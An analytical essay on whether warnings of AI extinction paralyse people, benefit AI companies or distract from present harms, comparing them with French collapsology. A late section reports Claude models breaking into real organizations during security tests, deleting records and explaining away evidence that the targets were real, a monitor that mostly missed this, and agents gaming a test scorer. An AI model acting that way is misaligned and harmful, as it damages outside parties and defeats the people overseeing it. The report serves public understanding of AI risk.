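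A better test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could tell randomly chosen people that informed experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 50% or 90%, tell half of each group about a treaty that might prevent it, and count how many write to their representatives. That would show whether people give up above some threshold, as the invented calculation about announced risks assumed, and whether a proposal for action matters when the odds are bad. A second round six months later would show whether any effects lasted.

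The evidence on distress and life plans is mostly anecdotal. Tenbarge heard from anxious readers after Coxon's thread, Ladish knew an alignment researcher who had lost motivation, and Chollet has complained about people who stop planning their lives. These reports show that some people are harmed, but not how many. Without a comparison, we also can't tell whether the cause is fear of extinction, fear of losing a job to AI, or exhaustion from working in a frantic industry.

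Leaving a career or giving up savings is also ambiguous evidence of resignation. Coxon took the danger seriously and left a well-paid job, giving up his equity, to protest publicly. A student who leaves university because she expects to be dead by thirty has made an equally drastic change for a similar reason. A survey that counted only disrupted careers would not distinguish between them. To measure resignation, researchers would have to ask what people took up as well as what they dropped.

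### Polls and protest groups

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll the month before found 73% somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Americans had by then heard a good deal about the risk of extinction from AI, and they had not become indifferent to it.

Neither poll shows that the warnings caused the concern. The summer's hacking incidents and the anger about data centres may also have contributed. The polls are even weaker evidence of whether people act, since a campaigner who collects signatures every weekend and a man who has stopped reading the news because he thinks everything is lost can both tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned.

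PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, was holding protests on several continents by February 2025. These protests refute the claim that talk of extinction always paralyses people, just as Semal's activists refuted the same claim about talk of collapse. But the group's growth can't show how the warnings affect people in general, because it doesn't measure how many people give up after hearing them.

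Growth in a campaign's membership can be a misleading measure of how a warning affects people. Suppose a warning reaches a million people. A thousand of them join a campaign that had a hundred members, and fifty thousand others decide that politics is useless and stop voting. The campaign has grown elevenfold, although fifty people gave up for every one who joined. Membership can also greatly understate a warning's effect, as it would if fifty thousand people wrote to their representatives but never joined anything. Some of the thousand new members may also have been activists already, who would have joined a different campaign that year if they had never heard of AI risk.

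Even an accurate count of joiners and dropouts would not measure a warning's full effect, because some listeners can do more than others. Bernie Sanders, for example, could respond to Coxon's thread with a bill to pause AI development. A warning could therefore discourage most of the people who hear it and still lead to a law. An experiment that averages over thousands of participants would miss this because it gives a senator the same weight as everyone else.

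## Evidence on who gains from talk of catastrophe and what it pushes aside

Even a warning that moves people to act can serve the companies that issue it or distract from harms that are already happening. Critics of AI doom have argued this mostly by pointing to motive and timing, but their case contains three checkable claims, all of which Benoit makes in a single sentence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
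|---|---|---|
| Talk of extinction makes people forget present harms | Concern about bias, jobs or energy use falls after people hear about extinction | Concern about present harms holds steady or rises |
| It brings AI companies money | Investors pay more after a warning that contains no other news | Investors pay less, or respond only to products and sales |
| It lets companies write the rules | Lawmakers adopt rules that companies drafted and that suit them | Companies fight laws based on the danger, or opponents turn the warnings against them |

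### Concern about present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

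The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans and repeated the main measures from the other two.

Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the third, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

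In the second experiment, however, the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten. But Hoes and Gilardi were testing 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and at the usual threshold about three would appear significant by chance even if all were false. After a correction for this, the result narrowly missed significance. In the larger third experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Based on the published figures, the margin of error for that result runs roughly from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. Reading a few extinction headlines is therefore unlikely to distract people much from present harms, but a small effect remains possible.

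The third experiment was a replication, but the same researchers ran it with people from the same survey site. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, still treats the study as the main evidence against the idea that individuals are easily distracted. It adds that the study does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

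The design also let participants give every harm a high rating, because they rated each one separately and didn't have to choose between them, as a newspaper must when it fills its front page. The surveys did ask people to rank the risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI, which are closer to real choices, but the published test of distraction uses the ratings. Reading five headlines is also a much milder experience than living through the weeks of coverage that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation.

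### The attention of lawmakers

Lennard and other critics are more concerned about politicians and the press than about what survey participants feel. Their claim is harder to test, partly because total attention can grow. Suppose a parliament spends 100 hours a year on AI, 90 of them on present harms. After a public scare, it spends 200 hours, half on extinction and half on present harms. Present harms now get ten more hours than before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 50%, so both critics and defenders could cite this case as evidence.

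Nobody appears to have done such a count for AI, and the available evidence is mostly argument and example. The review on anthropomorphism cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, including cyberattacks, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material. The Lords kept their priorities after hearing the extinction warnings, but their caution suggests that they saw some risk of distraction.

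### Investors

Investment in AI and talk of extinction have both grown enormously since 2022, which is consistent with the second claim but does little to establish it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT impressed investors and also made people afraid of how fast AI was developing, so investment and fear would have risen together even if neither caused the other. The New Republic's observation that companies like Anthropic issue warnings and then take in billions fits both explanations.

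To separate them, a researcher would need a share price to watch and a warning that contained no news about products, sales or regulation. Coxon's thread comes close to being such a warning, since he announced no new model. But Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public, so there was no share price to watch.

The closest thing to a test of who gains from such talk came on September 14, 2026, after Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had called for a slowdown in AI development. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* reports that the Nasdaq index fell 0.6% that day, the chipmaker Nvidia 3.4% and the memory maker Micron 5.3%. Nvidia's rival AMD fell 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). One market analyst said that shares in companies supplying AI equipment had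 fallen most in early trading.

The sell-off is weak evidence against the crude version of the hype thesis, which holds that talk of danger helps sell AI. The executives were proposing to build more slowly, which would mean fewer orders for chips, so an investor who thought extinction was nonsense had just as much reason to sell. A slowdown that hurts Nvidia might also help a leading laboratory keep its lead. The fall in the index was also small for a single day.

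Investors don't need to hear about extinction before they fund AI, since they also back companies whose leaders, such as Jensen Huang and Yann LeCun, dismiss the danger. By 2026 investors could also judge AI by its results. An OpenAI model solving the Navier-Stokes problem is far more direct evidence of AI's power than a researcher's fear of it.

The claim works better for the early years, when there was little to see. Wealthy founders pledged money to OpenAI partly because they feared AI in Google's hands. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so they were giving money out of shared fear rather than investing in a powerful product they expected to profit from. But the company that grew out of those gifts is now among the most valuable in the industry, and Seymour is right to include this in his account.

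The claim about today's investors would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give professional investors the prospectus of a fictional AI company, add a paragraph about the risk of human extinction to half the copies, and ask each investor to value the company.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill seems at first to be the best evidence for the third claim, because it seems to show a company warning that its technology could cause a catastrophe, lawmakers deciding they need a law, and the company supplying the text. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a milder account from Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see what Anthropic's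 published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the company had shared a version with a small number of offices.

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine AI companies and their most advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), a company could pay its own evaluator if the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

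Even then, Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block the model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

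Other safety advocates objected to the evaluators, who would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws on advanced AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model.

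Hashim compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from two House members that would set requirements for evaluators. He prefers Anthropic's provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research, but concludes that the company's business interests outweighed its safety concerns. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic then promised to rewrite the part about state laws.

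People who say that AI companies want to write the rules usually mean one of two things. Some think rich laboratories want strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The draft fits this explanation badly, because a cheap audit by an evaluator of the company's choosing would burden hardly anyone. Others think that companies under pressure will offer a mild law to head off a harsh one. The draft fits this explanation much better, but here the extinction warnings work against the company, because they are a large part of the pressure it wants to relieve.

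People who warn of extinction led the attack on Anthropic's bill, and their attack made the company retreat. That would be odd if they mainly served companies like Anthropic.

The draft law gives some support to Truthdig's claim that the hyped threat steers regulation toward the wrong targets. A government could not use it to block a model for its pollution, its use in surveillance or the jobs it destroyed. But the draft leaves state laws on child safety in force, and one of the harms it targets, a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage, is realistic.

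In December Amodei defended himself in a post of more than 2,200 words. 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, summarizes the post and the anger it provoked. Amodei accepted responsibility for the draft's overly broad wording on state laws but said he had never read the draft because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill. He said that for SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill, he had by contrast written several alternative designs himself and called the governor. He also said Anthropic had since pushed five other states for stronger laws than the one California eventually passed, and had played a key part in Illinois's law, which he called the strongest in the country.

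Many readers took this as a confession. One, Alexey Fateev, wrote that everything Amodei did was meant to win Anthropic more power and control over who could develop AI. Others suspected he wanted strict rules to suppress open models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's.

Fateev and Calvin both accuse Anthropic of serving itself, but Fateev objects to the strict state laws it supported and Calvin to the weak bill it drafted for Congress. A self-interested company might do both, but a critic who cites both as evidence should explain which rules would help Anthropic. Fateev's accusation would be much stronger if one of the state laws had a clause that Anthropic could meet and the developer of an open model could not.

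When Amodei again asked Congress to adopt his proposals at the beginning of December, they met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). His strongest evidence of influence comes from Illinois, but it is his own account of his importance.

### Companies that spend money against regulation

Amodei says that in 2024 every large AI company hated SB 1047, a bill based on fear of catastrophe, far more than they usually hate legislation. He also says he expected a veto unless at least one of them stayed neutral, and the governor did veto it. If his account is right, it is evidence against the claim that fear of catastrophe helps AI companies get the laws they want, since they should then have welcomed the bill. But Amodei has an obvious reason to tell the story this way, because it makes Anthropic look better than its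 rivals.

The political spending is better evidence because it costs donors money. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amodei says Anthropic has paid for efforts to counter it.

AI money is on both sides of the fight over AI laws, so it is hard to argue that the industry as a whole profits from talk of doom. Some of the people with the most to gain from AI are paying to defeat laws that such talk inspires. The narrower claim that Anthropic benefits from being known as the responsible company is still plausible. A reckless competitor makes that reputation more valuable, so the fight with Leading the Future may help Anthropic whatever happens to the laws.

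OpenAI is a harder case for everyone to explain, because Altman has warned of extinction while Brockman funds the campaign against regulation. A believer in the hype thesis can argue that OpenAI wants people to be afraid because fear makes its product sound powerful, and that the campaign spending keeps that fear from leading to regulation. This explanation is coherent, but the two men may also simply disagree.

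The thesis that AI companies gain from talk of catastrophe risks becoming impossible to refute. If a company that supports regulation is writing its own rules, and one that opposes regulation is protecting its profits, nothing a company does could count in its favour. Christiano made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's predictions, and the remedy in both cases is to set a test beforehand. Here, critics should say what a sincere company would do. A good test would be whether a company supports a law that lets an independent regulator stop that company's next model, and Anthropic's draft falls well short of this.

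### The "Hoax Buster" and the lawsuit

Warnings about AI have also caused trouble for the companies. On the day of the sell-off, President Trump wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world, as RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) reports. He compared the idea to warnings about climate change. He also attacked Amodei for wanting to slow down, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026), and said the United States must not lose the AI race to China.

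Anthropic's warnings made it enemies in the White House. Hashim sees the draft bill partly as the company's attempt to protect itself from another attack by a capricious administration. Yet Trump's position also suits the industry, since he has left the companies to police themselves. His outburst therefore fits both views, because it punished an executive for warning people but spared the executive's company any new federal rules.

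ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) describes posts in which Trump also denounced what he called a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. The president, who wants data centres built, treated fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as parts of the same campaign against him. This is a problem for Lennard's argument that talk of extinction draws criticism away from data centres.

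Two months later, on November 12, four nonprofits deliberately combined the two kinds of harm in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They asked a judge in San Francisco to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer groups. They include Public Citizen, a long-established consumer organization, and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. Their complaint covers both cyberattacks that have already happened and the possible end of humanity, although groups like these might be expected to resent the attention that extinction gets.

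The plaintiffs' complaint also cites as evidence statements by the companies' executives that their systems could cause catastrophic harm, and argues that building such systems breaks California's Unfair Competition Law. It lists five practices it calls unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The plaintiffs object that no other industry may treat the development of unsafe products "as inevitable". Like Katja Grace before them, they are accusing the developers of fatalism.

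A company that has told the public its product might kill everyone will find it hard to tell a court that nobody could have foreseen the danger. Ordinary advertising doesn't create this problem. But no court had ruled on any of this when the plaintiffs filed the case, and if a judge dismisses it, the warnings will have cost the companies only some legal fees. Even an expensive defeat would be better evidence about the companies' intentions than about the warnings' effect. The warnings would look foolish as a deliberate marketing plan, but they might still have brought in more money earlier than the companies lost.

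### The market for collapse books

The French collapsologists also had books to sell. Their first, *Comment tout peut s'effondrer*, had sold more than 100,000 copies by 2021. Knobloch (2023) notes in *L'auteur effondriste* that the publisher printed this figure on a red band around the new edition, along with the words "livre d'une génération" (the book of a generation). Yves Cochet's publisher instead used the back cover of his 2019 book, quoted by Citton and Rasmi, to warn readers that the idea of collapse is a hard drug and quickly addictive.

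Knobloch argues that the word "collapsologie" works like a brand. Journalists could recognize and repeat it, and readers could adapt it, calling themselves *collapsonautes* and their outlook *collapsosophie*. Pablo Servigne has said that the word began as a joke that the media took seriously, which may well be true, but he and his co-authors kept using it.

Assuming a price of €19 and a 10% royalty, 100,000 copies of their book would have earned Servigne and Raphaël Stevens about €190,000, or a modest €16,000 a year each over six years. Lectures and later books would add to the total. Anthropic, by contrast, was preparing to sell shares at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. If a warning raised that valuation by 0.01%, the increase would be worth $200 million, roughly a thousand times as much as the royalties.

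Money was perhaps not the main thing at stake for the French authors, and Knobloch is more interested in how they won trust. Readers can't yet check a prediction about the future, so they look at the person making it. Servigne appeared on television with a beard, untidy hair and worn clothes, among people dressed for the studio. His website showed him sitting cross-legged on a rock. He told an interviewer that his house in the country gave him time for his hens, vegetables and children. When a newspaper gave him one minute, with cheerful music, to say what to pack for the end of the world, he hesitated and smiled. The journalist described him as a star unaware of his own stardom.

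Cochet showed a television crew around his farm near Rennes, including a barn with enough water, wood and food for several years, and two horse-drawn carriages for when there would be no more cars. He murmured to his horse, "C'est toi l'avenir" (you are the future).

Knobloch calls this a posture, meaning a way of presenting oneself in public, not necessarily a pretence. Cochet spent money and effort on his carriages and Coxon gave up his equity, which is good evidence that both were sincere. But a simple life can also help an author sell books, because readers are more inclined to buy from someone who they see doesn't care about success. There is some evidence that Servigne wasn't seeking this advantage, since he became less active in the media toward the end of 2019, when collapse was most fashionable.

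The collapsologists' interest differed in kind from Amodei's. A collapsologist gains if people find the danger interesting enough to buy a book, but he doesn't sell oil and gains nothing if the danger grows. An AI company sells the technology it warns about, so it can profit from making the danger worse. Among AI risk advocates, Yudkowsky and Soares are the nearest equivalents to Servigne, because they also have a book to sell and a cause that depends on people believing in the danger. They would lose that cause if everyone decided that AI was safe, but they would not lose a product if governments banned superintelligence.

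Riesel and Semprun's older accusation, that ecological alarm strengthens the state and its experts, hardly applies to the collapsologists, who offered readers a life with less of both. Their publishing record gives some support to the more serious charge that they pushed politics aside. They had promised a book on *collapsopraxis*, which would deal with political action and the struggle against destructive powers. In 2023, eight years after *Comment tout peut s'effondrer*, Knobloch noted that it had still not appeared, although Servigne and a co-author had published a book in 2022 explaining collapse to children and their grandparents' generation.

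## Differences between ecological collapse and AI catastrophe that affect the comparison

Collapsologists and AI risk advocates have faced much the same charges, but a charge that fits one danger may not fit the other. Preventing ecological collapse would require changing how the whole world uses energy, whereas preventing an AI catastrophe would require stopping a few companies. The feared outcomes also differ, with societal breakdown in the first case and human extinction in the second.

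### Who could stop it

Almost everyone burns fossil fuels or depends on people who do. To end fossil fuel use quickly, a government would have to change how people heat their homes, get to work, grow food and make steel, and most other governments would have to do the same. In his 2022 essay on slow catastrophe, Dupuy reports that many experts think limiting warming to 2°C would take a deep change in how people live. Some speak of leaving capitalism, a revolution he finds hard to foresee in the decades when it would be needed.

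Far fewer people build advanced AI than contribute to ecological collapse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says that seven large American technology companies and a handful of other corporations control leading AI research, while the Chinese state puts vast resources into its own. They all need many specialized chips, which few factories can make, and data centres that are hard to hide. Governments could halt the training of the most powerful models without asking most people to change their daily lives or go without heating, though investors would lose money and some patients might wait longer for a cure.

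Fatalism is harder to excuse in the AI debate because it concerns the behavior of far fewer people. When Yves Cochet said that almost nothing could change the course of industrial society, he was talking about the habits of billions of people, whereas an executive who says that nobody can stop the AI race is talking about her own organization and perhaps a dozen in total.

Even a small group can fail to coordinate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among American developers that AI may soon need to slow down, but that no laboratory can do so alone. Companies can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and nobody can recall them afterward. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic did not sign an open letter defending this practice in summer 2026. In the company's statement, Dario Amodei warned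 of authoritarian governments building stronger models than America's, though he denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban on open weights.

Delay also affects the two cases differently. A ten-year delay in cutting emissions brings more warming, but fossil fuels become easier to give up as solar panels and batteries get cheaper. A halt to AI development becomes harder to enforce over time, because better chips and more efficient training methods will let more people build dangerous AI. After ten years, inspectors may no longer be able to monitor all of them.

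### What comes after

Collapsologists expect survivors. Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens described collapse as the beginning of a future, and Servigne hoped that a culture of mutual aid would replace one of egoism. This exposed them to the suspicion that they were escaping into a daydream, or even half welcomed the end of a society they disliked. In *Après l'orage*, Marius Gilbert (2026), a columnist for the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir*, doubted that self-sufficient communities could live in peace if the society around them had fallen into chaos.

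Neither suspicion fits someone who expects AI to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to retire to a village or enjoy the quiet. Someone who welcomed machines as humanity's successors would have no reason to campaign for a halt to AI development.

The hope of a better world is more common among people who want to build advanced AI. The transhumanists whom Dupuy describes accept a risk of extinction so that humanity can move beyond its present condition. But they hope to do so without a disaster, whereas the collapsologists see the disaster as what makes a better world possible.

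Extinction would also leave no survivors to prepare for, which rules out the collapsologists' best answer to the charge of resignation. Cochet could think collapse inevitable and still build carts, because carts would help the survivors. Someone who thinks extinction inevitable can try to delay it or make the remaining years pleasant, but has nothing comparable to prepare. True fatalism about extinction therefore leads to resignation much more directly than fatalism about collapse does.

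An AI catastrophe might still leave survivors. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* argues that killing every human would not be easy, even for an AI. If that is right, food stores and shelters would still matter, and so would the French critics' question of who would have access to them.

### A bang or a whimper

Dupuy took the title of his essay from T. S. Eliot's poem about the world ending "Not with a bang but a whimper". He suggests that people should perhaps fear a long worsening of present troubles more than a single disaster that would at least end those troubles. He thinks adaptation is the most likely response to climate change and the least cheerful, because people can adjust to almost any misery.

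Dupuy's example is Easter Island. In the version that Jared Diamond made famous, the islanders cut down all their trees and their society collapsed. Two archaeologists later blamed the loss of the trees on rats, which had arrived in the settlers' canoes and ate the palm roots. The islanders also lost the birds, and without wood for boats they could no longer fish in the deep sea. They did not starve, because they could eat the rats. The archaeologists call this a success story. Dupuy asks whether anyone wants to live like that, and adds that a slow catastrophe can still end in a sudden collapse.

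Paul Christiano had borrowed the same line from Eliot three years earlier. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he suggested that machine learning might cause a slow catastrophe by making people better at getting whatever they can measure, at the expense of what they can't. He rejected the usual picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise and quickly overpowers everyone. But he also described a "bang", in which some systems might learn to expand their own influence and cause a sudden breakdown.

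*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AI catastrophe without a rebellion. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies have to make things people want. Governments need taxpayers healthy and educated enough to work, and they need soldiers, who could refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

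If AI does most of the work, companies and governments no longer need people. Companies replace their staff and governments automate their armies because their rivals have done so. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Obvious remedies may only move the problem. For example, if the state supports everyone from taxes on AI profits, citizens depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

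The French objection to the idea of a single, sudden collapse has a parallel in AI, made by people who take the danger very seriously, but they draw a different lesson from it. For Raphaël Larrère and Jérémie Cravatte, partial and uneven breakdowns leave room for politics. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will put up too little resistance to a slow loss of influence, since each step looks like progress to whoever takes it. Dupuy's islanders, who kept adapting throughout their decline, are closer to this view than to Larrère's.

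Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios leave out politics, which is also what the French critics said of collapsology. He says the scenarios include every feedback that makes things worse and none that slows the decline, and so describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

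Opposition has appeared, including the protests against data centres and the petition by laboratory employees. But Jedlička's reply works only while people have something to withhold. A strike hurts an employer who needs workers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which employers don't need them. If both are right, people can resist, but only before they lose their jobs.

Gradual versions of either catastrophe are also harder to refute. Gilbert, who had thought the idea of sudden collapse was exaggerated, concedes that a gradual one has plainly begun. He cites the retreat of democracy, falling birth rates and environmental indicators that are nearly all bad. Yet he also says that the economy is growing and global health is still improving. If a society can be collapsing despite both, it is hard to know what would count as one that wasn't. Gradual disempowerment could become just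 as hard to refute if every new chatbot counted as a step toward it. But Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence, and they supply one possible measure, labour's share of American income. It has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a steep and lasting fall would support their account.

### Measured damage and machines not yet built

The evidence for ecological damage is direct, because scientists have measured the warming for decades and counted the disappearing species. The weak step in the collapsologists' argument is the inference from this damage that everything will fail together.

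AI risk advocates have less direct evidence than those who warn of ecological collapse, because nobody can measure a superintelligence that hasn't been built. For years they argued mainly from how training works, and in 2026 they gained some observations of weaker systems.

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during security tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer assessment. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

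| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used credentials from a system that installed it to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly called the environment a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside organization's systems | Took the internet for a replica, then stopped on realizing it was real |
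| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Treated them as part of the exercise |

Anthropic's researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from several points partway through its run and changed what it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to interpret them as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

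The assessment also traces part of the problem to a choice Anthropic made. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. There were weak signs that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. This could happen without anyone being greedy or careless, because people preferred the more convenient product and the company's tests had shown only a small difference in safety.

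These incidents support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training for success favours persistence. They also show that a company more worried about this persistence than most can miss it before release. But they aren't evidence of a machine with a hidden plan, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to escape oversight. About 700 OpenAI agents acted together in the Hugging Face attack, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were trying to trick a test's automated scorer.

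To cause extinction, an AI would need aims that outlast its task and the power to pursue them against human resistance, and the known remedies would have to fail. The evidence on those remedies is mixed. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The simulation pushed the models to misbehave, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. But in the original incident, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning about a simulation influenced it. When researchers hid that reasoning, the system flagged about half. Anthropic says that the problem of making much more powerful models reliably safe is still unsolved.

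In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos treats the summer's breaches mainly as failures of containment that decades-old security practice could have prevented. He is less interested in what the models were inclined to do. Proper isolation would certainly have stopped these four breaches, but not a separate case mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that case, British government testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorized actions online. An AI usually needs such access to be useful for office work or programming.

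The incidents should worry anyone who had dismissed such behaviour as science fiction, but they tell us much less about how likely extinction is. A climate scientist can extend a temperature curve and state the margin of error. Four break-ins are too few to extrapolate from in this way, and nobody knows how many it would take to distinguish Christiano's 15% from near-certain doom.

### Who gives the warning

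Most of what the public knows about the Claude incidents comes from Anthropic, the company that made Claude. The French debate had no equivalent, because the collapsologists didn't run oil companies and had no operations of their own to report on. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s, but the company spent years casting doubt on the subject in public, so its critics had to find out what it knew. Anthropic's critics have to decide how to interpret what the company itself announces.

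Some took the July disclosure for a boast. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether it was real worry or marketing, and quotes an analyst's mocking paraphrase in which Anthropic claims to be better than OpenAI because "We got 3". The question is reasonable, given the company's commercial interest. But the September assessment is hard to read as marketing, since it reports that the product explained away the evidence and that the company had released the worse-behaved version.

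Anthropic's two accounts of the incidents raise a different problem of trust. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to attack real targets because they took them for simulated ones. In September, it withdrew this and said it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. The first account was too reassuring, so people who worry that AI companies exaggerate should also consider that honest insiders may misunderstand their own models.

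Outsiders can correct such errors only if the company gives them access. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate for at least eight weeks, with employees free to share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that by October the company had given METR's researchers that level of access. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had six days on the premises. They took no payment, but the company could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from the removals they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

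AI risk advocates outside the companies are at a disadvantage because their readers can't independently check accounts of unreleased models. Those readers have to trust the builder or an evaluator the builder gave access to, whereas anyone who doubts Cochet can look up the temperature records and oil statistics he relied on. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to independent investigation, which would reduce this disadvantage whatever the companies' motives are.

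### Who suffers first

Cravatte objected to the collapsologists' use of "we" because disasters affect rich and poor unequally, giving the example of the rich eating well through the siege of Paris. This objection does not apply to an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. The rich might survive a few days longer in bunkers, but "we" would still be accurate.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon's remark that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Most humans take no part in the activity and are only its potential victims. Coxon's charge that two named companies were gambling was more precise, because it separates the companies from the people whose lives they risk.

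The possible gains from AI are also unequal, so the risk can be unjust even if everyone bears it equally. The founder of an AI company may become immensely rich if AI goes well. A woman with an incurable cancer might reasonably accept some risk of catastrophe for the chance of a cure, while her healthy grandson has sixty or seventy years to lose and much less to gain soon. A subsistence farmer may face the same risk of death as the founder without owning shares in the company or having a vote in the country where it is based.

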